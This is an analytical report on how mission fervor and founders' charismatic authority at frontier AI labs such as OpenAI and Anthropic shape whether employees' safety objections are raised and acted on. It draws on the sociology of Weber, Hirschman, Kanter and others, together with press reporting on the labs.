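# How mission fervor and charismatic leadership shape safety dissent inside AI labs

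## What must happen before a safety objection changes what a lab does?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the largest, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), developed around an unusually strong belief in their own purpose. They held that advanced AI could do humanity enormous good or enormous harm, and that it matters a great deal who builds it. This report calls such strong belief "mission fervor." Both companies also have founders whom many employees follow personally. These founders may therefore have what the sociologist Max Weber called charismatic authority, which is authority based on followers' belief in a leader's extraordinary qualities.

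Safety dissent occurs when people inside an AI lab, from junior engineers to board members, object that the lab itself is creating an unacceptable risk. Mission fervor could plausibly encourage or discourage it. People who took the job because AI might be catastrophic have every reason to look for problems and report them, but those who believe that the right lab must develop the technology first, and that its leader has more foresight than other people, have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Even when someone does object, the objection can still change nothing, for other reasons.

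### What the labs set out to do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its earliest tax filings, it described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and pledged that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

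But OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An employee who wants to slow a release can therefore cite the worry about racing, while a manager who wants to ship can cite the need to lead, and both are being faithful to the mission. The company repeated this pairing in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" and then argued that the upside was too great for society to give up on AGI.

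In its filing for 2024, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one line about AGI benefiting all of humanity, dropping the reference to safety and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability whom Gioino quotes, took this as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. The wording alone is weak evidence for that, since the new line is nearly the same as a sentence in the Charter and OpenAI's website still lists safety as part of the mission. Ebrahim's narrower point, that it is difficult to hold a board to a duty its mission statement leaves out, is more convincing. Since a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit has owned 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft, though it formally keeps control. The chief executive is Sam Altman, a co-founder. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852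 billion.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after a split. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in its incorporation papers that its original purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh that purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this gives directors legal latitude, for example over whether to deploy a system, but that it did not think latitude was enough.

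Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, shows that seven co-founders also hold power, together controlling 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board.

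Other frontier labs fit the pattern less well. Google DeepMind is part of a mature advertising business, and Elon Musk's AI operation is part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Safety teams at these labs test unreleased models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior, work on training methods that make models easier to control, build systems to monitor what models do, and advise on whether the safeguards are good enough for release. They usually have authority only to advise. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

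### From a hazard to a decision

For an objection to change what a lab does, someone has to notice a hazard, judge it serious, and raise it. Workplace researchers call raising a concern "voice" and withholding it "silence". The concern then has to reach someone with the power to stop or change the work, and that person has to act.

Each step can fail separately. An engineer may never see the test results that would alarm her. She may see them and decide, like everyone around her, that the work is important enough to justify the risk. She may tell a manager who softens the message before passing it on. Or the chief executive may hear the full objection, agree with it, and go ahead anyway.

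Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have recently taken the early steps of noticing a hazard and judging it grave, but the later steps are in doubt. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described many employees at the two companies as no longer believing that the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. But employees also told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks are.

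The companies dispute that last part. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to a delay in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, to allow for more security work. Mills does not trace either action to an employee's objection. But the anonymous sources chose to talk to a reporter, so they are not a random sample of the staff.

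Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee has a 0.9 chance of noticing a hazard and taking it seriously. If they do, the chance that they raise it is 0.5. If they raise it, the chance that it reaches someone with power is 0.5, and if it does, the chance that this person acts is 0.3. Multiplying the four gives a chance of just under 7% that the hazard leads to action.

| Invented case | Notices | Raises | Reaches | Acts | Result |
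| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6.75% |
| Everyone who notices speaks | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 13.5% |
| Everyone speaks, leaders act less | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5% |

If everyone who notices a problem speaks up and nothing else changes, the result doubles. But if the chance of action also falls to 0.1, the result is 4.5%, lower than at the start. In this example, speaking up more raises the result only if the chance of action stays above 0.15. It could fall below that in a lab that invites debate on everything while one confident founder makes every decision, so that objections become frequent, familiar and easy to set aside.

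The table covers a single employee, but hazards often have several witnesses. If ten people each notice and speak up independently at the starting rates, at least one will almost certainly raise the matter. But if the objection still has to get past the same managers and the same leader, its chance of changing what the lab does cannot exceed 15% (0.5 × 0.3). So one person's silence matters most when few people can see the problem. Independence is a generous assumption in a workplace with strong shared beliefs, where whatever keeps one person quiet probably keeps the others quiet too.

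### Leaving, arguing and staying quiet

An employee who is unhappy with the lab's conduct can leave, or stay and push for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and researchers still use his terms. Exit is leaving the organization, with or without a public explanation. Voice is any attempt to change a bad state of affairs instead of escaping it, ranging from "faint grumbling to violent protest" in the words of Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*.

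Hirschman thought that exit (leaving) is generally easy and that voice (arguing for change from within) is harder. Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much influence people expect to have. Loyalty delays exit because loyal members find leaving painful, and it can strengthen voice because people who stay have more reason to try to fix the place. It works best when members might still leave, because managers listen more closely to someone who might really go. But a loyal member may also stay quiet and trust that somebody will put things right.

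Two more of Hirschman's arguments fit AI labs closely. The first is that people who care most about quality are often the quickest to leave, so the organization loses its best critics. The second is that leaving doesn't let anyone escape a harm that falls on everyone. An engineer who resigns over a catastrophic risk is still exposed to it. Hirschman saw that this can keep people in a deteriorating organization, increasingly sure that they must stay to prevent something worse.

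Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice (speaking up rather than leaving), partly because people may find the effort of taking part in a cause rewarding rather than burdensome. If he was right, employees who joined a lab for its mission should be more willing than most to write a long objection, though that doesn't mean anyone will act on it.

The risks of speaking up at work are often more social than practical. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, meaning that members are confident the others will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. She illustrated this with an earlier study of drug errors in hospitals, in which nurses on two teams at the same hospital faced much the same hazard but had learned to expect opposite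 reactions to reporting it. One nurse explained that mistakes with toxic drugs are serious, so "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on the other team said, "You get put on trial!"

Warmth between colleagues does not guarantee psychological safety. Edmondson distinguishes it from cohesiveness because close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. Someone on a team of friends who share an ideal may find it very hard to say that the launch should wait.

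Edmondson tested her idea on 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behavior, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors, and teams that did more of this tended to perform better. She had also expected that people would need to believe the team could do something useful with the information before they spoke up. Once she accounted for psychological safety, that belief was no longer linked to learning behavior.

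A sense of futility may still silence some people in an AI lab. She measured teams' confidence in their own abilities, whereas a safety researcher may be wondering whether the chief executive would ever cancel a product. Admitting an error to teammates is also different from telling a founder that the company's main project is too dangerous.

### Four rival explanations

Silence and ignored warnings are common in organizations that have neither a grand mission nor a revered founder. We need to ask whether something more ordinary would produce the same behavior before blaming or crediting either one.

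Money is the most obvious explanation for why employees might keep quiet about safety. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that employees may censor themselves, particularly when a model's release or a rise in the company's value rewards everybody. Confidentiality agreements also give them legal reasons to worry about speaking up. Money affects the company as a whole too. Interconnects' 2024 commentary *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argues that labs drift toward ordinary big-tech conduct because the next generation of models costs so much, "not because the culture has changed". If money is the main cause of silence, employees should speak up less the more shares they hold, and those with no financial stake should speak more freely under the same leader.

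The race between labs mostly affects the final step. A chief executive can fully accept an objection and still proceed, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. If this explanation is right, objections that cause no delay should succeed and those that would cause months of delay should fail, whoever is in charge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI. The pretraining delay that Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned to Mills is slightly at odds with that reading.

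Ordinary hierarchy also discourages dissent, because people are wary of contradicting whoever controls their pay and prospects. Several US agencies have formal channels for dissent. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can file a "differing professional opinion" on a safety matter. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels, and retaliation has occasionally followed even though most agencies forbid it. Mission or charisma would therefore help explain silence at a lab only if its staff spoke up less than civil servants in a comparable position.

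The remaining rival explanation is poor governance, where nobody with power has to listen, or nobody who listens can overrule the leader. OpenAI has a "Raising Concerns Policy" for breaches of its safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework at 25% for speak-up culture because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. That score rates a document, so it is little evidence of how often people speak up. Employees can instead go outside the company, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US whistleblower law generally protects private-sector workers less than public servants.

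Well-written rules may also fail under pressure, as they arguably did when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days. At Anthropic, by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. That could weaken a check on the founders or give employees their own check on them, depending on how willing employees are to vote against the people they followed there.

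## What is charismatic authority, and what happens when it becomes routine?

An engineer might follow her chief executive's orders because her contract requires it, because people at the company have always deferred to whoever holds that job, or because she believes this particular person can see where AI is heading when others can't. In the last case, objecting to a launch means doubting the foresight that makes her willing to follow.

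In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (the English version of part of *Economy and Society*), Weber (1922) classified authority by why people accept it. He thought that self-interest alone made an unstable bond between a leader and his staff, and that even custom, affection and shared ideals were not enough unless people also believed the leader had a right to command.

### Three grounds for obedience

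Under what Weber called legal authority, people obey impersonal rules. They obey an official only because the rules gave her the post, and only on matters the post covers. Under traditional authority, they obey a chief whose position rests on long custom, which also binds the chief. Under charismatic authority, they obey one individual because they trust in that person's revelation, heroism or exemplary character.

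Under legal authority, an objector can argue that an official has exceeded the powers of the office, and under traditional authority, that a chief has broken with custom. Under charismatic authority, an objector can make neither argument, because the leader is the source of the rules.

Weber did not expect to find any of these types of authority in pure form. Altman, for example, holds a legal office under a board, regardless of how his staff feel about him. It is therefore useful to find out how much of the obedience at a lab comes from each type of authority.

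### How charismatic authority works

Weber took the word charisma, meaning "gift of grace", from early Christianity. He used it for a quality that leads people to set someone apart and treat them as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Charisma in this sense depends on how followers regard the leader, whether or not the powers are real. Weber's examples include shamans, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he suspected might have been a sophisticated swindler.

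Followers give a charismatic leader power by recognizing him. They do so freely, usually after some sign that his gift is real. But the leader claims authority because his mission is genuine, not because they agreed to his rule, and he holds that anyone called to the mission has a duty to recognize him. Weber noted that such leaders have always treated people who resist or ignore them as "delinquent in duty".

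The leader picks staff who seem to share the gift, regardless of their technical training or social rank. They answer a call and have no salary, promotion or fixed area of responsibility. The leader can step in whenever he thinks a follower isn't up to the task.

A charismatic leader has no formal rules or precedents to follow, so he decides each case afresh. Weber summed this up as "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". Nobody can appeal his decisions. If a second person claims the same kind of gift, only a contest can settle whose claim is valid, and the loser has committed a wrong that he must atone for.

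A charismatic leader who goes too long without success will probably lose his authority, especially if his followers stop benefiting. Chinese emperors had to do public penance, and sometimes abdicate, after droughts and floods, because such disasters suggested that they had lost the favor of heaven.

Weber also described purely charismatic leaders as hostile to ordinary business. Prophets live on gifts and war leaders on plunder, and both look down on earning a regular income. He conceded that this was often more an ideal than a fact.

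### From a following to a payroll

Weber thought that pure charisma exists only at the beginning of a movement. The followers want the group to last, but they also want families, secure positions and a predictable income. A few enthusiasts will live for the cause alone, but most people eventually need to make a living from it. Weber used the term "routinization" for the process by which personal authority turns into rules, offices and regular incomes.

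Losing its leader usually forces a movement to settle who will hold authority next. It can look for someone with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama, or consult an oracle. The old leader or his staff can name a successor. Charisma can also pass down through a family, or a ritual can transfer it to whoever holds a particular office, as ordination does for priests. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls this last result "office charisma," in which people consider the office sacred and it lends sanctity to the occupant's acts, whatever his moral character. A lab whose staff transferred their reverence from the founder to the founder's position would have solved its succession problem, but raising objections would be no easier.

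Routinization can also begin while the leader is still in place, and it rarely goes smoothly. Weber's *Economy and Society* (1978 translation) describes a typical conflict between people who hold authority through an office and people who still claim it through a personal tie to the leader. An early employee who can message the founder directly could easily have this conflict with a newly hired head of risk who has a formal mandate.

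Bureaucracy is at the far end of the process. Weber admired its precision, and it has several features that an objector would want. Written rules define each office's powers. People can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials owe loyalty to the purpose of their office, not to a person as disciples do. The law also protects some officials, such as judges in Germany, from arbitrary dismissal so that they can do their job impersonally.

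Incomes can become routine long before authority does. A lab could make its employees rich through shares and still give no committee the power to overrule the founder. Those employees would have a strong financial reason to stay quiet and nowhere to take an objection.

Anthropic shows how a founder's position can take legal form. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's stock market debut, explains that the founders' voting majority comes from a single special share, which they hold through Founder LLC. They would keep their votes even if followers lost faith in them, whereas a charismatic leader in Weber's pure sense would lose power. The article also notes that a pledge to give away 80% of equity is revocable, which recalls Weber's remark about ideals and facts.

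*Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei is worried that new hires aren't there for the company's mission, though the headline is considerably harsher than the worry itself. Weber would have expected such a shift in motives in any movement that grows quickly. Its effect on dissent is less clear. Employees who came for the salary may find it easier to say that the founder is wrong, but they may also care less about whether he is.

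### What the theory implies for objectors

Weber wasn't writing about safety researchers, so his theory's implications for them are a matter of inference.

If followers have a duty to recognize the leader, an objection can look like disloyalty. In an ordinary hierarchy, an objector risks punishment from her superiors, but her colleagues may privately agree with her and even admire her. In a charismatic group, we should expect her colleagues to disapprove too, because they see her as letting down a mission they share. This prediction is wrong if objectors keep their friends and influence, or if they lose only what a manager can take away.

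Because there is no neutral body, access to the leader should matter more than the quality of the evidence. A researcher in the inner circle might stop a launch with one conversation, while someone the leader doesn't know might fail to stop it even with better data. A case in which a lab's formal committee overruled its founder on something expensive, and the decision held, would count against the theory.

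Success is likely to discredit people who gave warnings, often more than it should. Suppose an objector believes a launch has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, the leader believes it has none, and a colleague thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the launch goes smoothly, the colleague should lower the objector's chance of being right only to about 47%, since a smooth launch was likely on either view. After five smooth launches with the same disputed risk, that chance should still be about 37%. Followers who treat each success as proof of the leader's gift would have dismissed the objector long before then.

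If charisma depends on success, a visible failure such as a serious accident should weaken the leader and suddenly give earlier objectors a hearing. It would be hard to explain in Weber's terms how a leader kept the staff's full confidence through repeated failures. Something else, such as voting control or the value of everyone's shares, would probably be holding the group together.

The prediction about routinization is less definite. Routinization should help objectors where it creates offices with real powers and protection from dismissal, but do little for them where it only secures incomes. This prediction could also prove wrong, since a lab might set up appeal bodies and protections and find that objections changed its decisions no more often than before.

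Charisma could also help an objector, because a leader who isn't bound by precedent can cancel a project overnight without winning over a committee. The theory therefore allows for objections to succeed under such a leader, but implies that the result depends heavily on that one person's judgment.

### When the cause itself has charisma

The American sociologist Edward Shils thought Weber had tied charisma too closely to extraordinary individuals. In his 1965 essay *Charisma, Order, and Status*, he argued that people also attribute it to institutions, offices and ideas that seem connected to the forces that order human life. This kind of charisma is usually milder and more spread out, and it can survive in a modern organization full of rules.

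Weber observed that even a bureaucracy's impersonal purposes can acquire an "ideological halo" and take the place of a personal master. He listed the business enterprise among the things that can have such a halo.

A lab that expects to shape the future of humanity is an obvious candidate. The *Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's culture for an article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). One former employee described the company's reasoning about its own growth: "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". That argument doesn't depend on Amodei, so another chief executive could use it too.

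If the charisma belongs to the cause, employees can criticize the founder in its name for falling short of what he taught them, and a believer may feel obliged to. It should be much harder to say that the cause is mistaken and that the lab shouldn't be building these systems at all. Shils's version therefore predicts that staff will tolerate "we are not being careful enough" far better than "we should stop". If colleagues received both objections the same way, the distinction between leader and cause would explain little about how they respond to dissent.

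### How staff describe the people who lead them

By Weber's test, a leader has charisma only if followers treat him as exceptional. Employees' statements about an AI executive are therefore better evidence of charisma than a headline calling him a prophet, a label journalists use readily.

Amodei best fits Weber's description of a charismatic leader. 新智元's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a long report by the technology news site The Information, reports that one employee credited him with foreseeing the future. Another spoke of him as carrying the singularity in his head, the point at which AI progress becomes explosively fast. He leaves pay, staffing and the organization chart almost entirely to his sister Daniela and focuses on whatever part of the company interests him. This is close to how Weber's leader behaves, intervening at will and having little to do with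 routine administration.

Anthropic also selected recruits for belief, at least in its early years. Even candidates for back-office jobs had a "culture interview", according to former employees quoted in a *Post* article excerpted on Slashdot. A hiring manager told one unsuccessful candidate that the interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview".

That was plainly a joke, and so is "Dario Vision Quests", employees' name for Amodei's twice-monthly company-wide talks. People who make fun of their leader this way are keeping at least a little distance from him, but they may also be making fun of something they recognize as real.

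*Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (Z Finance, 2026), a translation of The Information's report, includes an investor's remark that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive. This is weaker evidence of charismatic authority, because investors aren't his followers. The article also reports that he seldom listens to advice from outside his inner circle. That matters more for dissent, but a stubborn executive without charisma would do the same.

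Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned against thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". This doesn't settle whether he has charismatic authority, which by Weber's definition depends on how followers regard a leader. The larger difficulty is that a few striking quotations, mostly anonymous, are weak evidence of how a typical employee among thousands regards him.

The evidence on Altman is mixed. When OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, more than 90% of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI may have rehired Sam Altman, but AI needs more accountability* took this as a sign that staff had faith in him and believed in his vision. That may be right, but employees also had jobs and shares to protect.

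Former colleagues give a different impression of Altman. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes Kevin Roose's book on the AI labs, in which many of them complain that Altman tells different people different things and wonder what, if anything, he believes at his core. Former colleagues are more likely than current ones to have a grievance. Still, in Weber's account, followers trust a leader because of a mission they think they can see, and these colleagues couldn't see one. Roose says Altman has a gift for working out what each person wants and appearing to provide it, which could win enormous loyalty without much reverence.

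Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, may have been closer to a charismatic leader. Three employees who had worked with him told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. He led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" at a company party, and they turned the phrase into an emoji for their internal chat. But when he took part in removing Altman, most of the staff sided against the board, so whatever authority he had over them was not enough to keep them on his side.

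The evidence for Elon Musk's charismatic authority comes mostly from people outside xAI, his AI company. Pardon notes in *Company culture or cult?* that the Delaware judge who struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla thought his "superstar appeal" might have swayed the company's directors. Their awe of him would matter for governance, but it wouldn't show how AI researchers feel about him. Half of the twelve people who founded xAI had left by February 2026, which at least shows that working with him didn't keep them there for long.

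Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting protein structures. VandeHei portrays him as a scientist pushed into a race he didn't want. That might earn him deep professional respect from his staff. Such respect differs from devotion because a scientist who admires Hassabis for being right about proteins can still tell him he's wrong about a safety test.

### Departing leaders and rival labs

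When two people both claim the true mission and no court can decide between them, the loser naturally tends to leave and take some followers along. While Altman's dismissal was still unfolding, The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* interpreted it as "a religious schism" between people who wanted to push ahead and people who feared they were going too far. Engineers often leave technology companies to start new ones, so a departure should count as a schism only if those leaving claim that the parent organization has betrayed or diluted the mission, and followers join them because they accept that claim.

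Safe Superintelligence has some of these features. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI. The company announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. The founders didn't accuse OpenAI of anything by name, but they were offering its original purpose without its products, which is easy to read as a criticism.

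Thinking Machines Lab looks more like an ordinary startup. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with a team that included many former colleagues. She emphasized AI systems that people could understand and customize, and did not present the company as the true heir to OpenAI's mission. Its chief scientist, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI and later spent about six months at Anthropic. In January 2026, two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. These researchers were moving between employers that all wanted them, and did not have to atone for a wrong as Weber's losing claimant does.

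Anthropic may be a better example of schism than either, given its founders' lasting distrust of Altman. In all three cases, the parent lab lost people who might have objected from the inside, and another competitor joined the race between labs.

### Credit after the fact, and disciples with other offers

Employees may come to see a leader as extraordinary only because the company has done extraordinarily well. In a 1985 paper, the researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich called this tendency "the romance of leadership." They found that interest in leadership rose and fell with business performance. In their experiments, people gave the leader more of the credit or blame for extreme company results than for moderate ones, although such results have many causes.

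This is a serious problem for the evidence on Amodei. Employees were describing him as a visionary in the summer of 2026, when his company was about to become one of the most valuable in the world. That success might have produced both their reverence and, by raising the value of their shares, any reluctance to object, in which case the reverence would not explain the reluctance.

Weber's theory can explain part of this. He always treated success as the proof of charisma, and *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that he too located charismatic authority more in followers' recognition than in a leader's magnetism. Employees who give a founder too much credit may still defer to him. But to show that charisma *causes* silence, a researcher would need to measure what staff believed before the lab succeeded, or compare two equally successful labs whose leaders inspire different degrees of devotion.

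Six people from Amodei's inner circle chose to follow him and co-found Anthropic well before it had a product to sell. But his appeal at OpenAI had been far from universal. According to 新智元, colleagues there mocked his department as a self-righteous priesthood.

The pay and prospects of AI researchers are another reason to doubt that Weber's account of charismatic authority fits AI labs. The disciples Weber described gave up careers and lived on gifts. A senior researcher at a frontier lab has a large salary and shares, and several competitors would hire her quickly. She may like the founder's essays and still see her work as an ordinary job. Her position is similar to that of followers in a movement that has already become routine. Weber expected ordinary interests to matter more for such followers.

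If outside job offers determine who speaks up, the people whom rivals most want to hire should object most freely, and employees who would struggle to find equivalent work should keep quiet, however devoted either group is. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that elite researchers are leading a revolt inside their companies, as this explanation would predict. The revolt is hard to reconcile with the idea that charisma silences the inner circle, but easier to reconcile with Shils, because a researcher who reveres the mission and doesn't fear unemployment is well placed to accuse the founder of abandoning it.

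## How do high-commitment workplaces win loyalty, and what does that do to objections?

Employees can feel bound to a company without revering its founder. Sociologists call an organization a "high-commitment workplace" when it gets people to work hard mainly through shared values and belonging, with little close supervision. Since the 1960s they have studied several such workplaces, along with communes and religious orders that ask even more of their members. Most of these researchers wanted to know why people stay, and few asked what happens when a member thinks the group is making a mistake.

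### Communes that lasted

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied why some nineteenth-century American utopian communities survived for decades while others soon collapsed. She used historical records to compare what they asked of their members, first in the 1968 paper *Commitment and Social Organization* and then in a 1972 book covering 30 communities, nine of them long-lived. The Shakers and the Oneida community in New York State were among those that lasted, while Brook Farm, founded by New England intellectuals, closed after six years.

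Kanter identified six processes that build commitment. Two of them give members more to lose by leaving. In sacrifice, members give up something they value, such as sex or alcohol, and so come to value membership more. In investment, they hand over property that they can't get back if they go. Two others tie members to each other. In renunciation, members give up relationships outside the group, and sometimes exclusive ones inside it. In communion, they share work, meals and ceremonies.

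The remaining two bring members' beliefs into line with the group's. In mortification, members confess their faults or submit to criticism until they judge themselves by the group's standards. In surrender, they place their own decisions under a higher purpose or authority. Long-lived communities generally used many more of these practices than short-lived ones. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a summary of Kanter's book, describes the resulting commitment as instrumental (members would lose something by leaving), affective (they would miss the people) and moral (they would think it wrong to go).

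Mortification bears most directly on objections because it can look like openness. At Oneida, a member would listen while a committee or the whole community went through his failings. They were often blunt, but they were judging his character by the community's ideals. Similarly, people at a lab could often criticize each other's code, papers and reasoning frankly, but almost never question whether the lab should be training the next model.

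We can't tell from Kanter's work how often members of these communities kept quiet. As *The Value of Community* (2017) notes, she counted a community as successful if it lasted at least 25 years. A commune that settled its disagreements well and one that drove out every critic could both pass that test. Many of the long-lived communities were also religious, and shared faith may have kept people together whatever else the community asked of them.

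### When the group wants all of a person

In 1974 the American sociologist Lewis Coser called groups that seek a person's whole commitment "greedy institutions". *Contemporary Greedy Institutions* (Egger de Campo, 2013) summarizes the idea as a demand for "undivided time and loyalty", which people meet voluntarily in return for benefits that only loyal followers receive. Coser took his cases from history, including live-in servants, Jesuits, Leninist revolutionaries, and the Jewish financiers and advisers who served European princes.

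These groups held their members by weakening their other ties, without physically confining them. In Coser's account, a Jewish adviser at a Christian court was especially dependable because he had no local allies and could lose everything if the prince turned against him. The same dependence made it hard for him to object when he thought the prince was wrong.

Coser's argument is a historical interpretation, and he didn't measure anyone's willingness to speak, but it is a reason to ask where else an AI researcher belongs. If she has a professional reputation outside the lab and friends who think its plans are reckless, she has another standard to judge the lab by and somewhere to go if she falls out with it. If her housemates, her partner and most of her friends work there, she could lose those relationships as well as her job by arguing about a launch.

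### Engineers who joked, and teams that made their own rules

Gideon Kunda spent about a year in the 1980s observing and interviewing people in the engineering division of a large American technology company, which he called "Tech". *Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 1995) describes a firm that popular business writers admired for its culture and for having moved beyond bureaucracy. Its managers told engineers that they were free to do what was right, and taught the company's values in speeches, workshops and training sessions. Kunda called this "normative control", or steering employees by shaping what they believe and feel about the organization.

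The engineers worked extremely hard, some to the point of burnout, but they also made fun of the slogans. According to a review of the book in *Sloan Management Review*, the usual response Kunda found was irony, or "acceptance and detachment at the same time". The review concludes that the culture undermines itself.

Employees' jokes about their company's mission are ambiguous evidence about dissent. An engineer who can make such a joke has evidently kept some judgment of her own, but joking may also be a safe substitute for objecting, since everyone can laugh and then go back to work. Anthropic employees' "Dario Vision Quests" joke is ambiguous in the same way. To interpret it, we would need to know whether the people who make it also raise serious objections with Amodei.

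James Barker found stronger control at a company with no inspiring leader. In a 1993 paper he described a small circuit-board manufacturer under the pseudonym ISE Communications. The company had replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988, and Barker observed the teams and interviewed their members as the system developed.

The teams first agreed on broad values, such as getting orders to customers on time. They then worked out what those values required, for instance staying late when a shipment was behind. As new workers arrived who hadn't taken part in those discussions, the older members turned the understandings into strict rules. One team decided that anyone who came in late a third time and made no effort to change would be removed. Workers told Barker they felt more closely watched than they had under a supervisor, who sometimes left the room, because their teammates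 were always there.

These rules were hard to challenge because the workers had made them. A worker who resents a supervisor's rule can complain to colleagues. At ISE the colleagues enforced the rules, and a founding member who objected was going back on something she had agreed to.

This complicates one of the predictions drawn from Weber, that when someone objects under a charismatic leader, her colleagues will disapprove of her too. Barker saw colleagues policing each other in a factory that had no charismatic leader. If an AI lab's staff turn against an objector, their shared standards may be enough to explain it.

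Peer pressure can also work in an objector's favor. Barker's teams enforced attendance and delivery because they had started from those values. A team that started by agreeing that members must report any dangerous test result they see could enforce that rule just as fiercely, putting pressure on anyone who kept quiet.

### Five ways to build a start-up

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) asked founders what model of organization they'd had in mind at the start, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind now. They sorted the answers by what was meant to attach people to the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Most answers matched or came close to one of five types.

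| Model | Attachment | Selection | Control | Share of founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 34% |
| Commitment | Belonging, or "love" | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 13% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 11% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 7% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal rules | 6% |

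The other 30% of founders fitted none of these. About 3% of founders combined emotional attachment and hiring for fit with direct personal control, which Baron and colleagues called "an autocratic cult variant" of the commitment model. These firms are probably the closest match in the project to a mission-driven lab under a charismatic founder, but there were too few of them to say much about how they turned out.

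In a 2002 article on the same project, Baron and Hannan reported that commitment firms were the least likely to fail and the quickest to go public, although star firms gained more value once listed. Founders' successors tended to keep the commitment model. Of the 21 firms founded on or close to it, 71% still had it when the researchers visited, and none had become a bureaucracy.

It is less clear that the commitment model kept people from leaving. Firms whose current chief executive favored commitment had lower turnover than otherwise similar firms run as autocracies or bureaucracies. But among firms that had kept one model throughout, no type had significantly lower turnover than bureaucracy. Firms may therefore retain staff about as well with formal rules as with commitment, provided they had those rules from the beginning.

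### Changing what people signed up for

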